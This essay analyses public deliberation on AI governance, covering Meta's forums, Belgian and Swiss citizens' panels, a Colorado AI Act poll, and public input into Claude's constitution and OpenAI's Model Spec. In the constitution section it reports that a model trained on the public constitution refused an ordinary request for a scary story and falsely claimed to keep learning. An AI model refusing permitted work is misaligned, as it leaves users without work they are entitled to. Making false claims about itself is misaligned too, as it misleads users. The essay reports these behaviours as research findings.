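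The Industry-Wide Forum found that participants were comfortable with agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and wary of them in medicine and finance, though more open if they could approve the final action. Participants also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing from a user's location or language. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* names no product that changed as a result. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the findings underscored the importance of areas Cohere was already focusing on. That may be true, but it does not show that the findings changed Cohere's plans.

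Canning Malkin and Nardine Alnemr reviewed company-sponsored deliberation in *Big Tech-Driven Deliberative Projects* (2024). Critics of such projects mainly worry that a company can gain democratic credentials from the event while keeping control of the agenda and of what follows. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who favours public deliberation on how platforms should behave, has likewise criticised how little power participants have. This objection would apply even if every participant were perfectly informed, so a better briefing or a fairer speaking queue would not answer it.

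Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) notes that governments have used deliberative methods for decades and mentions constitutional change in Ireland. The Irish assemblies made recommendations, the parliament considered them in public, and the whole electorate voted on the amendments. In Meta's forums, by contrast, participants fill in a survey and Meta's teams decide how to use the results, which makes the forums a form of consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

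Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the forum as a complement to advice from experts and others, and says Meta shares the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them. Meta adds that because the forums deal with long-term questions, their influence may take time and spread over several decisions, and it promises to publish updates. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta also used the 2024 forum to bring in people from the Global South and to widen the range of topics open to public input. Chang and colleagues argue that opinions that did not change are valuable too, since people kept them after hearing the case against.

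This reply is partly persuasive. Publishing a forum's tables lets outsiders judge the sponsor against the results, which private market research does not. But they can only do so if the company also says which findings it rejected and why, and its accounts of the AI forums mention only findings it accepted. A company could promise, before the first survey, to answer each majority finding in writing within a year. The company would keep full control over its products, and people could see whether the forum had made any difference.

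Recording glasses would be a good place to start. According to UploadVR, Meta has been debating internally how to handle privacy in glasses whose AI would see almost everything the wearer does, and has not made a final decision. In Meta's forum, 72.7% of American participants and 51.8% of Indian participants ended up opposed to glasses that process everything around the wearer and automatically determine when to record.

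## Citizens' panels in Belgium and Switzerland and a US poll on the Colorado AI Act

Meta sells AI glasses, which is the most obvious conflict of interest in its forums. Governments and universities avoid that conflict in the consultations they commission, though they have their own policies to defend and budgets to fund. Belgium's foreign ministry held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, and a university in Lausanne held a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025. In October 2025, a deliberative poll asked Americans about an AI law that Colorado had passed but not yet begun to enforce.

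Participants in a deliberative poll rate the organisers' proposals, while members of a citizens' assembly write their own. Assembly members can therefore add an option that the sponsor left out, such as a rule on bystanders' consent, which was missing from Meta's proposals on what glasses may capture. But they have to agree on the wording, and confident speakers and good writers have more influence over a shared text than over other people's private ratings. Vague wording is also easier to agree on. For example, few people would vote against the Belgian panel's message that AI should help people without replacing them, but a specific tax on automation might well divide the members.

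Assemblies also take more time. The Belgian panel met for six days and the Swiss assembly for four, while Meta's 2023 forum lasted a weekend. Before the members start work, sponsors often promise an official response, commonly a written answer to each recommendation. British Columbia's government made an unusually strong promise in 2003, when it agreed to put its assembly's proposal for a new voting system to a referendum.

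### Selection by lottery

Not everyone invited to join a panel will take part, so organisers hold two lotteries. The first selects a large number of people to invite. The second selects the members from those who volunteer, with quotas or weights that make the group resemble the population in characteristics such as age, sex, education and region.

| | Belgium | French-speaking Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
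| Invitations | 16,200 | 7,000 |
| Volunteers | 1,170 (7.2%) | 177 (2.5%) |
| Members | 60 | 40 |
| Days of meetings | 6 | 4 |

The Belgian figures come from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). The Swiss ones come from the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). (EPFL is the federal institute of technology in Lausanne.)

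With so few volunteers, the panel's makeup depends heavily on how they differ from everyone else. If half the population finds AI interesting, and 15% of the interested and 5% of the uninterested accept an invitation, then 1,000 invitations produce 75 interested volunteers and 25 uninterested ones. The second lottery can correct this only if the organisers know who is interested and draw accordingly. If interest doesn't vary with sex, age or education, the final group can match the census on all three and still have 75% of its members interested in AI.

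The Belgian organisers expected people in less favourable socioeconomic circumstances to be less willing to take part, so they sent them half of the invitations. They paid each member €320 and provided childcare, and hotel rooms for those who lived far away. All 60 members came to the first session and only three dropped out later. The extra invitations seem to have worked fairly well, since ten of the 60 members had no more than a lower secondary education, compared with a target of about 13.

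They did not account for interest in AI, however. Before the first session, members gave the statement that AI has many useful applications an average rating of 4.9 out of 5, so nearly all of them agreed completely. No general sample of Belgians answered the same question, but the whole country would be unlikely to agree so strongly.

In Switzerland, the invitation asked people to fill in a questionnaire about AI and say whether they would attend, so the EPFL AI Center could compare the 734 people who answered with the 177 who volunteered. Volunteers were more likely to have a degree (49.2% against 44.0%) and less likely to place themselves clearly on the political right (6.8% against 11.2%). A weighted draw reduced the share of graduates to 37.5% in the final group, but raised the share of people clearly on the right only to 8.1%, or three people.

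These comparisons include only people who chose to answer, about one in ten of those invited. The centre suspects that the subject put off some people who felt unfamiliar with AI, though 53% of those who answered described themselves as not very or not at all familiar with it.

### The Belgian panel

Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024. Its foreign ministry ran the panel with Missions Publiques, a consultancy on citizen participation, and two other firms. The EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in December 2023, so the panel came too late to affect it. The ministry wanted the results to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029. It asked members how they saw the development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities AI brings, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five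 years.

On the first day, members saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications, in fields from health to defence. The organisers gave no introductory presentation because they thought it would impose a frame on the discussion. Experts answered the members' own questions the next day. A general introduction to AI and the AI Act seems from the timetable to have come on the second weekend, a month later. Members also questioned the state secretary for digitalisation. The organisers left out technical explanations of how AI works because they thought citizens contribute social and human expertise.

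Petit and Oleart (2026) criticise much of this in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They attended all three weekends but could follow only the French-speaking small groups. They argue that without a briefing, the demonstrations shaped members' first idea of AI, as did a reading list that included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of Microsoft AI. More than 40 experts took part, largely from research, consulting and business, and Petit and Oleart found no critics from trade unions or digital rights groups among them. They had also observed the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds, which Missions Publiques helped to run, and where a participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse in the last working session.

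Petit and Oleart's most serious evidence concerns the final weekend. They report that the organisers worried that members had been too critical of AI early on, and changed the line-up of experts to "re-balance" this. Organisers should adjust the evidence if members have misunderstood something or missed an argument, but adjusting it because of which way members are leaning steers the result. The oversight committee was not ideally placed to object, because its tasks included both promoting and supervising the panel.

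Petit and Oleart call the outcome "citizenwashing", meaning that the panel gave a democratic appearance to policies that the EU, under the influence of big technology companies, had already chosen. The panel's text gives this claim some support, since members wanted more investment, faster decisions and European companies able to compete with American ones. But members also called monopolies a possible danger to democracy, and suggested exploring a basic income and taxing the profits that companies make from using AI. Petit and Oleart write that members paid little attention to environmental effects, but one of the nine key messages is about these effects and proposes financial penalties for uses of AI whose benefits don't justify their footprint.

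Members openly disagreed with the AI Act on deepfakes, which they wanted it to treat as high-risk. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* even points out the distance between citizens' concerns and the act. This makes it seem less likely that the panel simply approved what the sponsor wanted, though the sponsor risked little by publicising a disagreement about a law that was already settled. On balance, the evidence that the organisers steered the process is stronger than the evidence that they got the text they wanted.

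#### How opinions changed

The members answered the same questionnaire at the start and the end. It measured attitudes on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Average score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| I trust the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |

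The organisers concluded that the figures confirm the "transformative nature" of citizens' panels. But the organisers had no control group, so they can't tell how much opinions would have changed anyway over two months of news about AI. The questionnaire also didn't test knowledge, and trust can rise because of a good explanation or an impressive demonstration.

The answer about employment is especially hard to interpret. An average of 1.5 means that most members rejected the idea that AI threatens employment, yet the same members approved a text that includes a forecast that 7% of jobs will disappear and lists higher unemployment among the risks. They may have taken "threat" to mean something that society could not manage, or they may have copied the 7% from an expert without giving it much weight in their own views. A few factual questions about jobs, asked before and after, would have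 helped to distinguish these explanations.

Members voted on each message at the end, and all nine passed almost unanimously. One member doubted that the panel knew enough about the economic system to devote a message to it, and another more or less agreed. A deliberative poll would have recorded these doubts as a few "don't know" answers. The panel kept the message, but added a disclaimer that it had not reached a fully developed vision and asked for a separate citizens' panel on the subject.

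#### The official response

The members asked for follow-up, and a representative of the foreign ministry guaranteed that their work would reach politicians. In Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*, the presidency's coordinator, Hendrik Van De Velde, said that society must be heard on subjects such as AI. AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BEEU final event* reports that Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, said at the closing event that nobody should be left behind. None of these statements commits anyone to accept or answer a particular message. Such a commitment would have been difficult to make, because the organisers had asked for a broad vision and discouraged recommendations on what the EU should do.

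### The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

The EPFL AI Center organised and partly funded the Swiss assembly, together with researchers at the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that promotes assemblies whose members are chosen by lottery, designed the process. Members of this assembly did get an introduction to AI on the first day, when Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, explained how it developed, how it works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. They then met two national politicians, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens. On the second day they heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss organisation concerned with technology and science.

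They grouped their concerns into eight issues, narrowed these to five, and wrote proposals for society and for policymakers on each. They wanted:

- a federal office for AI and new technologies
- a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses
- a label for works that humans have created
- an independent body to audit ethical compliance
- secure funding for AI research

The members' examples of who should receive the research funding began with EPFL and included Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to develop. So the members recommended state funding for the institution that had paid for the assembly, hosted it and supplied its main speaker. Nothing suggests that anyone asked them to do this. Salathé's introduction reasonably covered open models and Swiss initiatives, and people who have spent four days at a university may well think of it when they discuss research. But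 an organiser can benefit from a consultation without intending to, and it would have been easy to invite someone who thought the money should go elsewhere.

The 39 of 40 members who completed the exit survey rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11 on average. This is good evidence that members did not feel pushed, but weaker evidence that the information was balanced, because they could hardly have noticed that a speaker they had never heard of was missing.

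Members also reported a more favourable view of AI, and the change was statistically significant. The final report on the assembly describes no knowledge test or control group. Deliberation made people more positive about AI in Belgium, in Switzerland and in all eleven samples from Meta's forums. The sponsors include a company, a ministry and a university, so commercial interest alone can't explain the pattern. But they all recruited volunteers and relied heavily on experts who work with AI.

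The survey of 734 residents can be compared with what the assembly chose to discuss. Of those surveyed, 81% were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, 65% about privacy and 59% about job losses, and the members made proposals on all three. The survey also found that 63% were concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their preamble, the members call for limits on how far AI systems can decide for themselves, but none of their detailed proposals addresses this. Perhaps members judged after four days that other problems mattered more, or perhaps none of the speakers told them what a government could do about it. A second survey of the members on the same concerns would have shown which explanation was right.

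Nobody in authority seems to have promised in advance to respond to the proposals. The members hoped they would be "well received", and the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* offers the report as a guide for policymakers and civil society. The centre plans to publicise the proposals and explore how future debates could use them, but leaves it to others to act on them.

### The Colorado poll

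A US poll was about something more concrete, Colorado's AI Act, which the legislature passed in 2024. The act covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or which tenant to accept, and placed duties on developers and deployers, the businesses that use the systems. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado deliberated on the act's proposals in October 2025. They discussed consumer rights, the use of AI at work, in medical care and in housing, and what the law should require of developers and deployers. The control groups had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado.

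The lab's overview of the poll gives these numbers but no ratings, so it doesn't show which proposals gained or lost support, or what participants learned. The sample sizes do show how large a change would have to be before anyone should take it seriously. For an answer that half the sample gives, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 52) = 0.136, or about 14 percentage points

If 60% of the Coloradans polled supported a proposal, support in the state could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, even if the sample were perfectly random. The margin of error for the national sample is about 7 points. The comparison of the 52 participants with the 67 controls is subject to the uncertainty of both groups, so a gap between them has to exceed about 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

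Changes in the same people's opinions are easier to detect, because each person provides their own baseline. Suppose ten of the 52 switched from opposing a proposal to supporting it, and three switched the other way. Support would rise by seven people, or more than 13 percentage points. But if switchers were equally likely to switch either way, an imbalance at least that large would occur about 9% of the time.

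The national sample gives more precise estimates, but most of its members live outside Colorado, whose law they were discussing. It is suitable for informing other states or Congress, but the 52 Colorado residents are the relevant group for the state's own legislators.

### The negotiations over the same law

While the lab was polling, organised interests in Colorado were in their second year of arguing over the act's text. A state task force had met to suggest changes, but Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report* describes how its members split into public interest groups and technology industry groups, which agreed on very little. BSA, a trade association of software companies, set out the changes it wanted line by line in *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a marked-up copy of the act. On the other side, Government Technology reports that more than 50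 civil society organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, supported the bill that postponed enforcement from February to June 2026.

A new working group then negotiated a replacement. CAID (2026), a project that tracks state AI legislation, calls it the governor's workgroup, while Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes it as a bipartisan legislative committee. An opinion piece, Colorado Politics' *From pause to progress* (2026), credits skilled facilitation for the agreement. Both sides also faced a deadline, a federal lawsuit and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws, which probably also helped. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the original act and its replacement, called the first version "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor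 signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. The main differences, taken from Mondaq, Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) and the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), are these:

| | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by algorithms | Specific duty of care | Existing discrimination laws apply |
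| Risk management and impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Notice that a system is involved | Required | Required |
| After an unfavourable decision | Ways to challenge it | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review on request |
| Start date | June 30, 2026, after a delay | January 1, 2027 |

Only the state attorney general can enforce the new law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. As of October 2026 it has not taken effect, and the Federal Trade Commission has objected that Colorado has not narrowed its rules enough.

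It is hard to say whether the new law matches what informed Coloradans want, and better figures from the poll would answer only part of that question. Participants deliberated on the 2024 act, months before the replacement existed. They could judge impact assessments, which the new law dropped, and notices, which it kept, but not the merits of trading one provision for another. Negotiators spend most of their time on such trades. A consumer group may give up impact assessments to secure human review, for example, and a participant's support for both doesn't show whether they would consider that a good trade. To find out, the lab would have to ask participants to choose between whole packages of provisions.

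Other evidence suggests that the new law partly matches public preferences. In the Rutgers survey, very few US adults would let AI make final decisions on hiring or loans unsupervised. The law lets people ask for a human review after an adverse outcome, but an applicant who doesn't know about this right, or is too discouraged to use it, can still be turned down for a job without anyone checking the decision.

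The organisations in the negotiations could help shape the text or refuse to support it, which puts them near the partnership rung of Arnstein's ladder. But a tenant rejected by an algorithm could take part only through a group that claimed to speak for her. The deliberative poll let ordinary residents hear the arguments and answer for themselves but gave them no power over the result. The legislature could have combined the two processes by asking a panel of residents to examine the negotiated framework before the vote.

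### Which questions an assembly can decide

The Belgian organisers thought that citizens should discuss values and leave technical matters to specialists. They also feared that detailed recommendations would soon be out of date. Petit and Oleart object that most of the politics is lost when the discussion leaves out who builds, owns and profits from the technology. Members can say that AI should respect European values, but they have no chance to ask whether the EU should encourage a particular use of AI at all.

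Both assemblies produced proposals that support the organisers' caution. Belgian members wanted to move deepfakes into the AI Act's high-risk class because the harm is serious, which is a value judgement that citizens can make as well as anyone. But the high-risk class mainly imposes duties on suppliers, such as risk management and human oversight. Someone who makes a political fake with a tool from outside the EU may never deal with a supplier that follows those rules. The proposal may therefore do little to prevent the harm, even if the members were right about how serious it is.

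Labelling raises the same difficulty. Both groups wanted people to be able to distinguish human work from AI output. The Belgians suggested labelling AI-generated images, while the Swiss preferred labelling human creations and mentioned blockchain and encrypted signatures as proof. A digital signature can show who signed a file and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the signer created it. An engineer could have quickly explained to both groups what each kind of label would achieve.

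This is an argument for better technical advice, but technical rules also contain choices about values. Under the framework that the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) negotiated, a refusal counts as an "adverse outcome", but a worse price or worse terms count only if they are material and reasonably likely to limit or effectively deny someone's access. This definition determines whether a tenant who has to pay a larger deposit because of an algorithm can find out why. Sixty citizens could decide whether that tenant deserves an explanation, even if they might not draft the definition well.

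It seems sensible for members to decide what result they want, for specialists to draft a rule, and for members to test the draft on cases like this one. The Belgian panel wanted a somewhat similar arrangement for government, in which independent experts advise publicly and elected politicians make the final decisions and explain how they used the advice. Assembly members would have to meet again after the specialists finished, and neither the Belgian nor the Swiss timetable included such a meeting.

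### A citizens' track in international AI governance

Many of the decisions that concerned the Belgian and Swiss members are outside their governments' control because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. In *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024), Tim Davies of Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public participation in decisions about data and AI, describes attending the launch of the Belgian results while he was studying options for a global assembly. The design lab behind Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* used interviews and workshops in mid-2024 to work out those options.

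Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) outlines several ways to organise public deliberation on AI. A core assembly chosen by lottery from many countries could work alongside community assemblies that people organise themselves. Local partners could hold discussions in a common format and combine the results in one report. Digital platforms could gather views from far more people, but the discussion would be shallower. Alternatively, an expert body could pay to add questions about AI to existing deliberations, for example on the environment.

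The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance, with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat. It launched a white paper in July 2026, around the time of a series of events in Geneva, and published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the end of that month. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

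The campaign's supporters include research institutes and groups from Uganda, India and Latin America, and Missions Publiques, a company that would be a natural candidate to run a global assembly. Petit and Oleart attribute part of the growth of citizens' panels to lobbying by the firms that organise them, and report that Missions Publiques had pressed the European Commission for a panel on technology. The company's experience is useful to the campaign, but it should probably not help decide whether the world needs more citizens' panels, because it sells them.

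A global lottery would also have to divide few seats among many people. If 100 members represented the world in proportion to population, India would have about 18 seats, China 17 and the United States four, while Belgium and Switzerland together would have a quarter of a seat. This treats individuals equally, but most of the communities that AI affects would have no seat. Community assemblies could fill the gap, since any group can hold one. However, the groups with the most money and free time are likely to hold the most assemblies, unless the campaign finds a way to pay for other groups' assemblies.

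## Public input into the rules for Claude and ChatGPT

The citizens' panels in Belgium and Switzerland addressed governments, which have little direct say in how chatbots answer. The companies that build chatbots decide that, partly by writing rules for their models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both tried to let the public change such rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on them, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the most widely supported ones. In 2025, OpenAI asked just over 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot answers, and looked for cases where their rankings differed from those implied by its own rules.

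### Writing a constitution by vote

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, starts from a constitution, which is a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." An AI system uses these principles to choose between many pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce answers like the preferred ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as more transparent than training on the choices of paid raters, because anyone can read the principles and argue about them. The method also makes public input technically simple, since the developer can replace the list without changing the rest of the training.

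Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe making such a swap in *Collective Constitutional AI*. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, though its tools could not cover race. The organisers invited only people who said they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months, because a pilot without this filter had attracted spam. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT requires much less interest than reading and talking about AI, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than the general public.

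They voted on Polis, an open-source website where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. The organisers wrote 21 seed statements to get the vote started. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34, which is what you get by dividing the votes by the number of statements instead of the number of people.)

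The instructions told participants that the rules would directly instruct a chatbot and that they would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. Participants could open a list of frequently asked questions, but they had no other briefing, no experts to question and no discussion with each other.

### How Polis scores consensus

If a simple majority decided which statements became rules, a large group could outvote a small one every time. Polis tries to prevent this by sorting voters into opinion groups. The software places people with similar voting records near each other on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into clusters. It found two groups in the 2023 exercise. (The published chart gives them 708 and 386 members, 92 more people than took part.)

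The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how the non-profit behind Polis then scores each statement. For every opinion group, the software estimates the chance that a random member agrees:

(1 + agreeing votes) / (2 + votes cast)

It multiplies these estimates across the groups. Adding 1 to the agreeing votes and 2 to the total votes stops a handful of votes from counting for too much. With no votes, a group's estimate is 1/2, and with three agreeing votes out of three it is 4/5.

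Suppose that there are two groups, of 300 and 100 people, and that everyone votes on statements X and Y. The numbers are invented.

| | Statement X | Statement Y |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 90% agree: 271/302 = 0.897 | 70% agree: 211/302 = 0.699 |
| Smaller group | 30% agree: 31/102 = 0.304 | 70% agree: 71/102 = 0.696 |
| Overall support | 75% | 70% |
| Polis score | 0.897 × 0.304 = 0.27 | 0.699 × 0.696 = 0.49 |

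A majority count ranks X first. Polis ranks Y first, because most of the smaller group does not support X.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* nevertheless describes the 2023 exercise as "a kind of rule by the majority". This seems unfair, because the score was designed to prevent majority rule, but it is right about many minorities. The score protects people only if they vote alike on enough statements to form a cluster. Suppose that people with a disability make up 5% of each of the two opinion groups, and all of them oppose a rule that everyone else supports. Support is then 95% in each group and the rule scores about 0.90, close to the exercise's highest score of 0.96. Organisers who want to hear from such a community have to ask its members directly about the norms they want.

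Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, point out that multiplying the groups' approval rates can also reward lopsided support. If two groups make up 70% and 30% of voters, and 60% of each group approves a statement, the score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If everyone in the smaller group approves but only 43% of the larger group does, overall support is still about 60%, but the score rises to 0.43.

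Missing votes are probably a bigger problem for the 2023 exercise. Blair and colleagues took complete ballots from French election studies, hid some of the votes and recalculated the scores. The Polis ranking became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half of the votes remained. When they also imitated the way Polis selects which statements to show, the ranking at low voting rates tended to run opposite to the true one. In the 2023 exercise, the 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, at most 14% of the 275,550 possible on the 275 statements that survived moderation.

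Each statement received an average of 139 votes, of which about 49 would come from the smaller group. If 85% of that group really agrees with a statement, the estimate from 49 votes could easily be off by 10 percentage points, enough to move the score from 0.72 to 0.64 or 0.81. The cut-off for the constitution was 0.723, so chance must have decided whether some statements near it were included. This matters less for most of the statements, because participants agreed on them, and a statement that nearly everyone likes will score well however the software draws the groups.

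### From votes to principles

Two people from Anthropic and two from the Collective Intelligence Project turned the public's statements into principles. The organisers first removed or rewrote statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or badly phrased, which left 275. Some of these decisions were about policy as well as quality. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. That was a fair description of the model in 2023, but an AI agent with email access could report illegal activity, and people might well disagree about whether it should.

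To set a cut-off, the organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own "Standard" constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas too. With two groups, the resulting threshold of 0.723 corresponds to about 85% agreement in each. The organisers wanted the two texts to be comparable and feared that a very different length might disrupt training. These are sensible reasons for an experiment, but they made the cut-off depend on the length of Anthropic's list rather than on how much agreement a rule needs before it is legitimate.

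The team then merged similar statements and reworded them to fit the template "Choose the response that...", ending up with 75 principles. Merging removed any sign of how often people had proposed an idea, and rewording sometimes changed the meaning. For example, the team incorporated "AI should never control humans" into a principle that favours the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". This replaced the public's prohibition with a comparison, which favours one of two responses even when both violate the prohibition.

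Huang and colleagues think the seed statements are unlikely to have made a material difference, because they were only 21 of the 275 statements. But the wording of nine seeds is easy to recognise in the Public constitution, and five of those nine came from the Standard constitution. Participants did endorse them, which is some reason to include them, but they must account for part of the overlap between the two texts, which share roughly half of their concepts.

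The public text puts more emphasis on objectivity, accessibility for people with disabilities and encouraging good behaviour. It also includes very vague principles, such as preferring the response with "the most good qualities". *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) finds that highly ambiguous statements on Polis make supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents, which suggests that the consensus score does not generally favour vagueness. These principles may have survived because nobody objected to them.

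Contested ideas mostly dropped out. Two seed statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare, failed for lack of support across the groups. *Computing Consensus* (2026) argues that the people who promote Polis as a way to save democracy are also promoting a particular idea of what democracy is. In this case the idea was to keep what people agree on and leave the rest undecided. But a model still has to answer when liberty and welfare conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge leaving such trade-offs to the model.

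### What the public constitution did to a model

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. Both models were closely related to Claude Instant 1.2, a long-outdated model from 2023, so their scores are useful mainly for showing the effect of changing the constitution.

| | Public | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
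| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo points measure how often one model beats another when people compare them side by side. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the models equivalent in harmlessness, although they also report that the Standard model's lead was barely statistically significant. In a test of social stereotypes, the Public model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

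The Public model did slightly worse than the Standard model at matching Americans' answers on a test built from opinion surveys, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. The likely reason is that it declined to give opinions more often, which fits the public's request for an impartial chatbot.

None of these tests measures whether a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle. The best evidence is a set of paired answers that Huang and colleagues published. Some of these answers suggest that participants could not have known what they were voting for.

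One public principle favours the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model refused, while the Standard model began one about someone alone in a house at night. People who agreed that AI should not be scary were presumably thinking of menacing machines rather than ghost stories. Another principle favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to be continuously learning. The Standard model answered more accurately that experience did not change what it knew. This popular principle about learning seems to have led the Public model to make a false statement, even though its constitution repeatedly favours truthful responses.

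Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour and letting them deliberate. The screening questions selected people who already knew something about AI, but the exercise did not teach them anything or check what they knew. It also had no second vote to show whether opinions were stable. The published data would allow a rough check of whether wording affected the votes, because many near-identical statements, such as "AI should not have bias" and "The AI should be unbiased", remained in the vote. If their scores differ a lot, the votes are an unreliable basis for rules.

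### Comparing public judgements with the Model Spec

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public document first released in May 2024. Some are hard limits that neither users nor developers can override, but many others are defaults that they can change.

Participants in the study in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) did not have to read this document. About a third lived in the US, and the rest in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. All had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four answers to each prompt: three that OpenAI had generated to represent different realistic opinions, and one from its model GPT-4o. They also gave reasons for their rankings and wrote their own criteria for a good answer.

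OpenAI then built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that reads the Spec and ranks the same four answers. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, people and the ranker disagreed on the order of slightly more than one of the six pairs per prompt, on average, and random ranking would score 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

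The 80% agreement with the Spec is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with each other. If two random participants also agree 80% of the time, no single set of rules could do much better, but if they agree 95% of the time, the Spec is missing something nearly everyone wants.

OpenAI also warns that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influences how it interprets the rules. So the ranker might agree with people partly because it learned similar preferences in that training, regardless of what is in the Spec. One could test this by giving the ranker an empty Spec, or one with several rules reversed, and measuring how much its agreement with people falls.

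#### How disagreements became proposals

OpenAI drafted changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, which was automated, a reasoning model studied the disagreements and proposed new wording, and the ranker tested whether this wording brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed points the automated process missed, such as that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI says having a researcher do this will not work well as the number of participants grows.

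OpenAI called a proposal a clarification if it fitted the Model Spec's existing principles, and a change of principle if it did not. After an internal review, it adopted some proposals, deferred others to later work, and set others aside on principle or because they were not feasible. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, gives the guidelines on political content as the part that OpenAI updated.

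OpenAI also published a section on proposals it had not adopted. Its explanation suggests that the two areas that stood out were political persuasion and erotica. Ranking one political message does not show a person what could happen if a chatbot wrote millions of them, each tailored to its reader. Someone who approves of an erotic story may not have considered whether the model can determine that the user is an adult, or whether some users will become emotionally dependent on the model. The reviewers also considered whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent, and what product changes were already under way.

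These are good reasons not to adopt a majority's ranking automatically, but they also show that the participants lacked information OpenAI considered relevant. The company could have told them about the risk of mass persuasion and asked them to rank the answers again. It would then have known whether its decision had public support or overruled people who had heard its argument.

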